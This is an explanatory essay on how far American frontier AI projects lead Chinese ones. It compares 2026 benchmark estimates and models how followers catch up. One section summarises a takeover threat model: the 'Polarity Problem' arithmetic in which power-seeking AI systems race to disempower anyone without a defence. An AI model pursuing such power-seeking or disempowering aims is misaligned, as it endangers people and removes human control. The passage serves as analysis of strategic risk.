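# Lead times between frontier AI projects, and how several AI powers could avoid conflict

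## What a lead is, and who is competing

In artificial intelligence (AI) development, a lead is the time by which one frontier project is ahead of its nearest rival. A frontier project is a company or state programme that trains AI systems with capabilities at or near the best in the world. In late 2026, the most important rivalry is between the United States and China. A handful of American companies build the most capable systems, and a handful of Chinese companies are some months behind.

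Governments and companies care about the length of the lead for conflicting reasons. A leader with enough time could slow down and make its systems safer. It could also press on and try to turn the lead into lasting power over its rival, and a rival that expected this might act first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Zilan Qian took up this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

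### Lead time and capability gap

Lead time is the calendar time between the leader reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much more able the leader's best system is than the follower's on the same date. On a graph of capability against time, lead time is the horizontal distance between the two projects' curves, and the capability gap is the vertical distance. People often confuse the two, which is a mistake because they can move in opposite directions.

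The same lead time can mean a small or a large gap in capability, depending on how fast capability is growing. Suppose two projects are on the same curve, seven months apart, and capability is measured by the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can do reliably. In this invented example, the leader's system now manages 16 hours. If task length doubles every seven months, the follower is one doubling behind and its system manages 8 hours, which makes it a weaker product of the same kind. If task length has instead been doubling every month, the follower is seven doublings behind, a factor of 128, and its system manages seven and a half minutes.

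With a lead of L months and a doubling time of d months, the leader's task length is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. A follower can therefore halve the lead and still fall further behind in task length if the doubling time shrinks by more than half. A seven-month lead with seven-month doublings gives a ratio of 2, while a lead of three and a half months with monthly doublings gives a ratio of about 11.

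Whether an analyst needs the lead time or the capability gap depends on the decision. A leader who pauses uses up calendar time, so the lead time determines how long the pause can last before the follower catches up. A cyber command that wants to know how well its defences would hold up this month needs the capability gap. Nobody can observe the lead time for the leader's newest capability until the follower reaches it, so any earlier figure is a forecast.

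### Whose lead over whom

People use the word "lead" to mean one company's lead over another, one country's lead over another, or the lead of the best unreleased model over the best public one. Suppose that an American company, A, finishes a system in January. Another American company, B, matches it in March, and a Chinese company, C, matches it in August. A leads B by two months, and the United States leads China by seven. If A alone had paused for four months before finishing, B would have finished first, and the American lead would have shrunk only to five months. A company that says it cannot slow down because of China may in fact be worried about a domestic rival.

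An unreleased model that is ahead of every public one makes the other two leads harder to measure. If A keeps its January system in-house until the autumn while B and C release theirs immediately, an outsider who compares public models will date the American arrival to March and put the national lead at five months. The true lead is seven months, and the two-month difference is the lead of A's unreleased model over the best public one. Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to select partners, according to *2028* (2026), the company's policy paper on competition with China.

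The error can also go in the opposite direction. Many Chinese companies publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping their best ones proprietary. Closing the weights hides little by itself, because outsiders can still test a model that a company sells through its servers. Export limits would hide more. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, the leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, although the press had reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced ones.

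### The competitors

The main American frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta spending heavily to keep up. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent.

The two groups differ greatly in spending and staff. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned $650 billion for 2026. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian's figures.

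Companies build the leading models in both countries, and each government supports its own country's companies. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China is funding a domestic chip industry, an effort Chan likens to the Manhattan Project, and steers its AI companies through a growing number of administrative rules. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* contrasts this with an American approach that relies on voluntary commitments and existing agencies. In October 2026 President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days to assess the risks and recommend a federal role.

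### What each side is after

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. Leading American labs want to build it. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the dominant theory among these labs is that AI systems will take over more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems, making progress self-reinforcing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has set 2028 as a target for AI that builds its own successor.

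The American government's aim is less definite: it wants American technology to stay ahead. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general, so its frequent use of the phrase is no evidence of a plan to build a system far beyond human ability. The phrase appears, for example, in the name of the Super Intelligence Dialogue with China, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

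Observers disagree about what China wants from AI. Chan told a House select committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want a general-purpose technology that will raise output in manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research and government services, and that their main programmes, from the national AI plan of 2017 to the recent "AI Plus" initiative, aim at that. Chinese companies, he said, are competing to make models cheaper to run, to get people to adopt them, and to put AI into robots and cars, though he named DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that do talk about achieving AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) had made much the same case seven months earlier. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, puts more emphasis on control, saying that Chinese officials want AI used at every level of the economy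 in forms they can monitor and steer.

Anthropic's paper, by contrast, describes the Chinese Communist Party as "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power". It cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, and Chinese military strategists who see AI as the means to catch up with American forces and eventually pass them. It adds that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented labs pursuing frontier AI.

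Anthropic competes with those labs and wants tighter chip controls on them, which is a good reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked them in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He doubts that AI will transform national power by 2028 or that armies can field new AI capabilities within weeks. He also thinks Anthropic overrates China's ability to put technology to use. Chinese businesses, for instance, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

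The two readings of Beijing contradict each other less than they seem to, because a government can want to lead the world in AI without staking its resources on AGI. Anthropic counts domestic adoption and worldwide distribution among the fronts of the competition, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. The main question is what Chinese leaders would do if they came to believe that AGI was both close and decisive. Chan attributes China's current priorities partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so those priorities may change if the shortage ends.

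Chinese policy documents have moved somewhat towards AGI. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a line about exploring pathways to it. The Chinese term is ambiguous and can mean merely "general-purpose AI", and in 2017 a reader could safely take it that way. But as Qian points out, the new plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so it can no longer be read that way. Still, AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the fixed goal it is in Silicon Valley.

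Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes a stronger claim, treating an early speech by Xi Jinping as presupposing AGI ambitions even though he did not use the term. That is hard to test, because almost any ambitious speech about technology would fit. The party and cabinet guidelines of October 2026 suggest a more ordinary mix of ambition and caution. As The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports, they call for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power, but they also promise to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, which would be odd if China were in an all-out sprint.

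Declared aims are weak evidence because a company can do the relevant work under another name. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial firm, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found over 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian notes that neither called this recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that improves itself, and an analyst counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents would have missed both.

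The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but that the Chinese state is not running a crash programme to build it, at least for now. The American lead is therefore over those companies. Beijing's intentions matter for the later question of how much help the companies would get if the state changed its mind.

### One power or several

In a unipolar outcome, one actor ends up able to dictate to all the others, while in a multipolar outcome several powers hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms of much of this debate, uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his fuller definition, under which the agency must also be able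 to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a world government that everyone had agreed to would qualify.

Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on how the leading project's lead compares with the time it takes to go from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, the nearest rival will probably not have started it before the leader finishes. If it takes years, several projects could go through it at the same time.

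The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein turned a version of this question into arithmetic in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. Their actors are power-seeking AI systems rather than states, but the structure carries over. The first actor begins its climb, finishes it, and can then start to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower anyone without a defence. The second begins its climb later, by a lag equal to the lead time, and can start on a defence only when the climb is over. Both climbs take equally long in the simple version, so their length cancels out. The result is a single winner whenever

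attack time < lag + defence time.

If the lag is seven months and a defence takes two months to build, any attack that the leader can prepare in under nine months succeeds. With a lag of one month, the attack has to be ready in under three months. If a defence takes longer to build than an attack, the first mover wins even with almost no lead. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag is probably a matter of months while attacks and defences take days, and get a probability of at least 92 percent that there will be a single winner. They chose those inputs to show the method, not as estimates.

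The simple model assumes that one attack can settle the contest for good. This is its weak point when applied to states, because it is far from obvious that any attack could do that to a country with nuclear missiles at sea. Bostrom calls superiority on that scale a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a lead of some months could ever yield one depends on weapons and defences as much as on AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a multipolar world would be safer for humanity than one with a single dominant AI system. If one in ten powerful AI systems has values compatible with ours, a single winner has a one-in-ten chance of being compatible, while a large population of systems would include some allies. This argument holds only if the systems fail more or less independently, and developers who copy one another's methods may well produce ten systems with the same flaw. They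 also concede that a long conflict among several powerful systems could kill people as bystanders, so the case for a multipolar world depends on the systems staying at peace.

### The order of the judgements

An analyst has to start by measuring the present lead and stating whether it is between companies, between countries, or between unreleased and public models. That measurement alone doesn't show whether the lead will last. The analyst also needs to know why followers catch up and what slows them. Any projection depends on those causes, especially one in which AI systems do much of the research. The analyst should then assess what the projected lead is worth, since today's lead may have disappeared or grown much larger by the time AI systems are powerful enough to be decisive. An analyst can sensibly choose how much of a lead to use for safety only after judging what those months would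 otherwise have achieved.

If a lead cannot secure lasting dominance, or if trying to secure it would be too dangerous, several AI powers will have to coexist. Deterrence comes first among the ways to do so because it requires no agreement. Its threats make false alarms dangerous, so rivals also need crisis channels. Negotiated limits require more trust than either, and a government will accept them only as far as it can verify that the other side is complying. The size of the lead matters for verification because the closer the rivals are, the less time a cheat needs to get ahead.

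## Measuring the present lead

Analysts infer the lead from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that they give to many AI systems and score in the same way. The scores show the capability gap between systems on a given date, but analysts need a further calculation to turn that gap into a lead time. They do this in several ways, and the estimates published in 2026 range from no American lead to a lead of ten months. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in what they compared and how, and less from real changes in the lead during the year.

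### Dating the follower's score

The most direct way to measure the lead is to compare the release dates of two models: the follower's best model, and the leader's first model that scored at least as high. The lead is the time between them.

Many published figures for the lead use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average is based on scores through December 2025.

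A later table from Epoch AI allows the same comparison for June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, scores 152.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.4, so GLM-5.2 was seven months behind. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which came out in May and scores slightly higher than GLM-5.2, was six months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

These estimates are imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for GLM-5.2 is 149.0 to 159.7. GPT-5 passed the bottom of that interval in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro passed the top in April 2026, so the calculated lead could be anywhere from under two months to ten. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because Epoch fits all the scores together and some errors will shift every model's score in the same direction. Even so, a difference of a couple of points can change the result substantially. If GLM-5.2 had scored 155, the first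 American models above it would have been those released on 5 February 2026, and the calculated lead would have been just over four months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, looks back along a scale of its own. It borrows a technique called item response theory from school testing, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

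1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then scales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

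Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lead six months. On cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older than GLM-5.2. The July tests left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had scored 46 percent against GPT-5.5's 79, so the results do not establish that China gained two months on the United States between May and July.

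*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the most detailed retrospective on cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also had the models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Overall, the institute puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

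That summary is slightly too favorable to DeepSeek. Its model got less far into the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was behind the cyber frontier even when it was new. However, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### Dividing the gap by the yearly gain

An analyst can also take the gap in points and ask how long the leader normally needs to gain that many:

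lead in months = 12 × (gap in points ÷ leader's gain in points per year).

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on the ECI. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a slightly earlier starting date gives about 15. The follower is then 12 × 8/14 = 6.9 months behind at the slower rate and 12 × 8/15 = 6.4 months behind at the faster one.

The 8-point gap comes from a real comparison, in which the lag was different. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on the ECI from January to May 2026. They found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months.

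Dividing the gap by the frontier's pace assumes that the frontier climbs steadily, and it doesn't. If a leader that has been at 150 points for months releases a model today that scores 158, a follower at 151 is now 7 points behind, which division turns into six months. Looking back gives a lead of zero, because the leader had no model as good as 151 until today. A milder version of this happened in the spring of 2026. The frontier rose from 154.7 points in December to 161.3 in April, a pace of about 18 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes a little over five months.

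Revisions to the index may explain some of the rest. Based on the scores in Epoch's June table, the best open models from January to April were four and a half to six months behind when they were released.

Looking back follows the definition of lead time, but its estimate can jump with each new release. Division gives a steadier estimate but depends on a trend that may have changed. An analyst can easily use both. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was 8.6 points behind the frontier, and both methods gave a gap of about seven months. When the two estimates differ by several months, the likely reason is a recent jump in the frontier.

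### Percentage gaps

Newspapers usually report the lead as a percentage, and their figures make it look tiny. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7 percent. The figure compares the models' ratings on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and ByteDance's best model had 1,464.

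Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A difference of 39 points means voters prefer the stronger model about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, that preference would stay the same, but the gap as a percentage of the rating would fall to 1.6 percent. Comparing this percentage with the 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points is also misleading, because the earlier gap was measured on a set of ordinary benchmarks.

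Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, has tracked the percentage gap between US and Chinese AI through the year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, which covers the analysts' report of 5 October, gives a gap of 3 percent. On the LiveBench ranking, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

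This series at least follows scores that have a meaningful zero, but they also have a ceiling, and the percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach it. If the leader scores 60 out of 100 on a test and the follower 40, the gap is a third of the leader's score. If they score 98 and 96 a year later, the gap is only 2 percent, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes as the leader and may be just as many months behind as before. On LiveBench, if 100 is full marks, DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more marks than Anthropic's.

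The choice of benchmark makes an even bigger difference. CAISI's May results allow the same comparison between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on several tests. DeepSeek was level on a set of university-run mathematics contest problems, 6 percent behind on graduate-level science questions, 9 percent behind on a public programming benchmark, 44 percent behind on a private one and 55 percent behind on hacking challenges. Converting any of these gaps into a lead time requires finding out when an American model first reached DeepSeek's score.

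Rankings are even worse, because they depend on how many rivals have released something lately. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it had beaten the best American models in Arena's front-end coding tests, and that officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index, which like the ECI combines several benchmarks. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It dropped because American companies had released new models.

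Government tests had already pointed to a larger gap in at least one field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, put it well below the American frontier. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting browser flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did on about 20. The two institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lead in months.

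### Public tests and private ones

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and train for them. The questions in a private benchmark are secret, so a model's score on it is better evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar work. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, from June 2026, describes an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs are training their models for the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

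CAISI found the same pattern in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model was about as good as two-month-old American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, it scored 74 percent to Claude Opus 4.6's 79. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models translate software tools into other programming languages, it scored 44 to Opus 4.6's 60. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on the science questions, so a badly configured model probably doesn't explain the gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but it did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench.

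Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes mild tuning to benchmarks as standard practice across the industry, not just in China, with many companies buying training data for whichever tests they are behind on. Chinese labs have an extra reason to do this because their scores directly affect their share prices and ability to raise money. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI can overrate models whose developers have optimised for its benchmarks, and sees some evidence that open-weight models are prone to this.

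Outsiders have to take the results of private tests on trust. Only CAISI can run PortBench, and CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests a political agenda, and points out that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed roughly constant while CAISI's chart showed it growing.

That is a reasonable objection to the trend but a weaker one to the eight-month figure. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and an analyst at a Norwegian research institute separately reached a similar figure. CAISI's next assessment also moved in China's favour, and an agency trying to show a widening gap would be unlikely to have published it.

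### The estimates side by side

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used other people's data to put open-weight models in general four to eight months behind closed ones. In June an official of the institute told a reporter that the lag might be only five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The open lag is not quite the same as the Chinese lag, though people often treat them as the same because most of the best open models are Chinese. The highest Chinese score in Epoch's June table belonged to Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model.

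The most recent retrospective comparison is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On a version of the ECI that covers only cyber skills, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from 27 November, cites an Epoch report, apparently this one, for a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This overgeneralizes from a finding about hacking. The article also forecasts that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months because Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open models, but shows no calculation for the nine-month figure.

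| Published | Estimate | Comparison | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 to 8 months | Open and closed models | Other groups' data | UK AISI |
| Data to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | China and US | Look-back on the ECI | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | 2.7% | China and US | Percentage of Arena rating | The Next Web |
| May 2026 | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US | Look-back, partly on private tests | CAISI |
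| May 2026 | 4 months | Open and closed models | Look-back on the ECI | Edwards and Emberson |
| June 2026 | 5 to 7 months | Open models and leading systems | Official's remark | Figueiredo |
| June 2026 | 4 to 6 months (public tests), 8 to 10 (private) | China and US | Public and private tests compared | Hindustan Times |
| July 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | GLM-5.2 and US | Look-back, partly on private tests | CAISI |
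| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, cyber only | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Look-back on the institute's own tests | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Open models and the frontier | Mozilla's estimate, no method given | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | 3% | China and US | Percentage of LiveBench score | The Straits Times |
| Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months, cyber only | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Look-back on the cyber ECI | Barry |
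| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | China and US | Forecast | Tom's Hardware |

The sharp rise in the American lead within eight weeks, as shown in the October and November rows, may be misleading because Artificial Analysis changed its index after June. In June the best American model was about 17 percent ahead of the best Chinese model on that index. Tom's Hardware has since reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a 38 percent lead.

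Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gave that model 60 points. The best Chinese model in November scored 13 points lower, but nobody believes it was that much worse. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had added more private material to the index to make it harder for labs to game, and had regraded some of the old tests. A new version with more private questions will also tend to widen the measured gap, even if the models haven't changed.

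Epoch's index also shifts, though less. Between its December 2025 and June 2026 tables, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.6 points and GPT-5.1 fell from 150.2 to 149.8. The gap between these two finished models shrank by 2.4 points, or about two months of progress, because Epoch had refitted the scores to new data.

### What unreleased models do to the estimate

Nearly all of these estimates use public release dates, so they leave out the lead of unreleased models over public ones. From April 2026, for example, only partners selected by Anthropic could use Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI counted the model's cyber results that month among the largest jumps it had ever seen. The first Mythos-class model on public sale, Claude Fable 5, came out about two months later, on 9 June. A lead measured from public releases could therefore be about two months too short.

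In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi accepts that one can argue GLM-5.2 lags by four to seven months, but only by ignoring the Mythos models, going by public release dates, and making other concessions.

Two months is too large a correction for some skills, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws (57 percent to 41), but only slightly better on PortBench and somewhat worse on hacking challenges. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro scores a fraction of a point above Fable 5. Analysts should therefore add about two months to a lead based on release dates when they are measuring exploit development, but little or nothing in this case when they are measuring general ability.

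Both figures leave out the time that Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic before April, which outsiders can't easily measure. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so correcting only the American dates would exaggerate the lead.

The release date can be an unreliable marker. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. CAISI also tests American models with some of their safeguards turned off, so its scores measure capabilities that ordinary customers can't fully use.

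### Turnover among the companies

The leads between American companies are much shorter than the American lead over China. GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has held it for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks.

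The median time that a model stays on top is seven weeks, but this doesn't measure one company's lead over another, because some models were overtaken by a newer one from the same company. GPT-5 Pro took over from GPT-5, for example, and GPT-5.5 Pro from GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5 Pro led by only half a point, far inside the error bars. Comparing releases from OpenAI and Anthropic gives a rough guide to the lead between companies. Anthropic's Fable 5 nearly matched GPT-5.5 Pro about seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro's release, and in February the two companies had released nearly equal models on the same day.

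Some American companies are further behind. In Epoch's June table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max 153.2. Google's model was closer to Alibaba's than to OpenAI's, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, at 148.9, was behind several Chinese models. On this index, the American lead in mid-2026 came mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both paused, much of it would disappear immediately, at least until Google or another American company released a better model.

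### A range, and what to check before quoting it

The best estimate of the American lead over China in general ability in late 2026 is six to nine months between publicly released models. CAISI's two assessments gave eight months and six, and both ways of using the ECI gave six to seven in June. Private tests gave eight to ten, but they were done before GLM-5.2 came out. The estimates of three or four months deserve less weight, because they rest on public tests or come without a stated method. Seven months is a reasonable figure for calculations that need a single number. The reports from November suggest a lead in the upper half of the range, but nobody has yet published a proper look-back for that month's models.

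The range for cyber skills is four to seven months, and the most recent estimate is seven. Unreleased models could add as much as two months to either range, depending on the skill.

Before quoting any figure for the lead, an analyst should check the following:

1. Whether it compares countries, companies, or open and closed models.
2. Which skills the tests cover. A result on hacking tasks is no guide to mathematics.
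3. The date of the comparison, and whether either side had just released a major model.
4. Whether it is in months, points or percent. A percentage needs a look-back on the same benchmark before it says anything about time.
5. How many of the tests were private, and who ran them.
6. Whether all the scores come from the same version of the index, and how wide their error bars are.
7. Whether the clock starts at public release or at the first outside evaluation, for both sides.

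## Why followers catch up, and what slows them

An American lead of six to nine months is short compared with the country's lead in the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years and six weeks later. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists other technology races, including those for the hydrogen bomb, satellites, and missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed in just under four months. The United States deployed multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union did.

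The lag in the hydrogen bomb race depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a full-scale two-stage device in November 1952. A Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 got part of its energy from fusion, which would make the lag nine months. But the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage weapon until November 1955, which would make it three years. When AI capabilities are dated by benchmark scores, the lag between projects likewise depends on what score counts as having the capability.

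Commercial leads are harder to count. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked for examples of companies or research projects that were at least three years ahead of serious competitors. People suggested Google's search engine and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which gave its researchers networked personal computers in the 1970s. Xerox lost that advantage when mass production let any business buy equally good equipment. Someone also suggested NASA's half-century lead in sending people to the Moon, but that lasted largely because nobody else thought the trip worth the money. These anecdotes don't show how often long leads occur, but they do suggest that such leads are rare where rivals are well funded and want the same thing.

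Even with stolen blueprints, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and plutonium plants to get a bomb. An AI follower has easier options. It can buy or rent chips, read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, and train its own models on answers from the leader's products.

### The catch-up formula

A simple model shows how long a shortage of compute should hold a follower back. Suppose the leader reaches some capability today by using an amount of compute C. The follower has R times less, or C/R. If its compute grows c-fold a year, it will have (C/R) × c^t after t years. Better methods meanwhile reduce the compute that the capability requires by a factor of a each year, to C/a^t. The follower catches up when the compute it has equals the compute it needs:

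(C/R) × c^t = C/a^t.

Rearranging gives (ac)^t = R, and therefore

lag in years = ln R / ln(ac).

The table shows the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute whose own compute triples every year.

| Yearly fall in the compute required (a) | Lag when R = 10 | Extra lag if R doubles to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold | 9.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 16-fold | 7.1 months | 2.1 months |

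The lag grows only with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a leader gains little time by widening it. If a and c are both 3, a ninefold gap produces a lag of one year, and a two-year lag requires an 81-fold gap.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which implies an *a* of about 2.8. Their confidence interval for the halving time, five to 14 months, implies values from 5.3 down to 1.8. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the figure was about 4. A value of 6 is a little above Epoch's range, and 16 would mean a halving every three months. The higher values are still worth considering, because Epoch's researchers measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Much of the progress since then has come from later stages of training, which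 that measure largely misses.

The present lead of about seven months fits a tenfold compute gap if *a* is close to 16, but only a 3.6-fold gap if *a* is 3. So we can't tell from the lead alone whether Chinese labs have more compute than people think or are getting more out of the compute they have.

Above all, the formula assumes that methods spread freely, so that the follower can use every improvement as soon as the leader can. If improvements reach the follower s years late, the lag becomes

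(ln R + s × ln a) / ln(ac).

Secrecy adds more to the lag when methods are improving quickly. With the same tenfold gap and tripling compute, a six-month delay adds three months to the lag if a is 3, and a little over four months if a is 16.

The model also assumes that the two sides have equal data and skill, and that a new method saves as much compute in a small training run as in a large one. R is the gap between the training runs that matter, which can differ greatly from the gap between two countries' total chip stocks.

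### Chips

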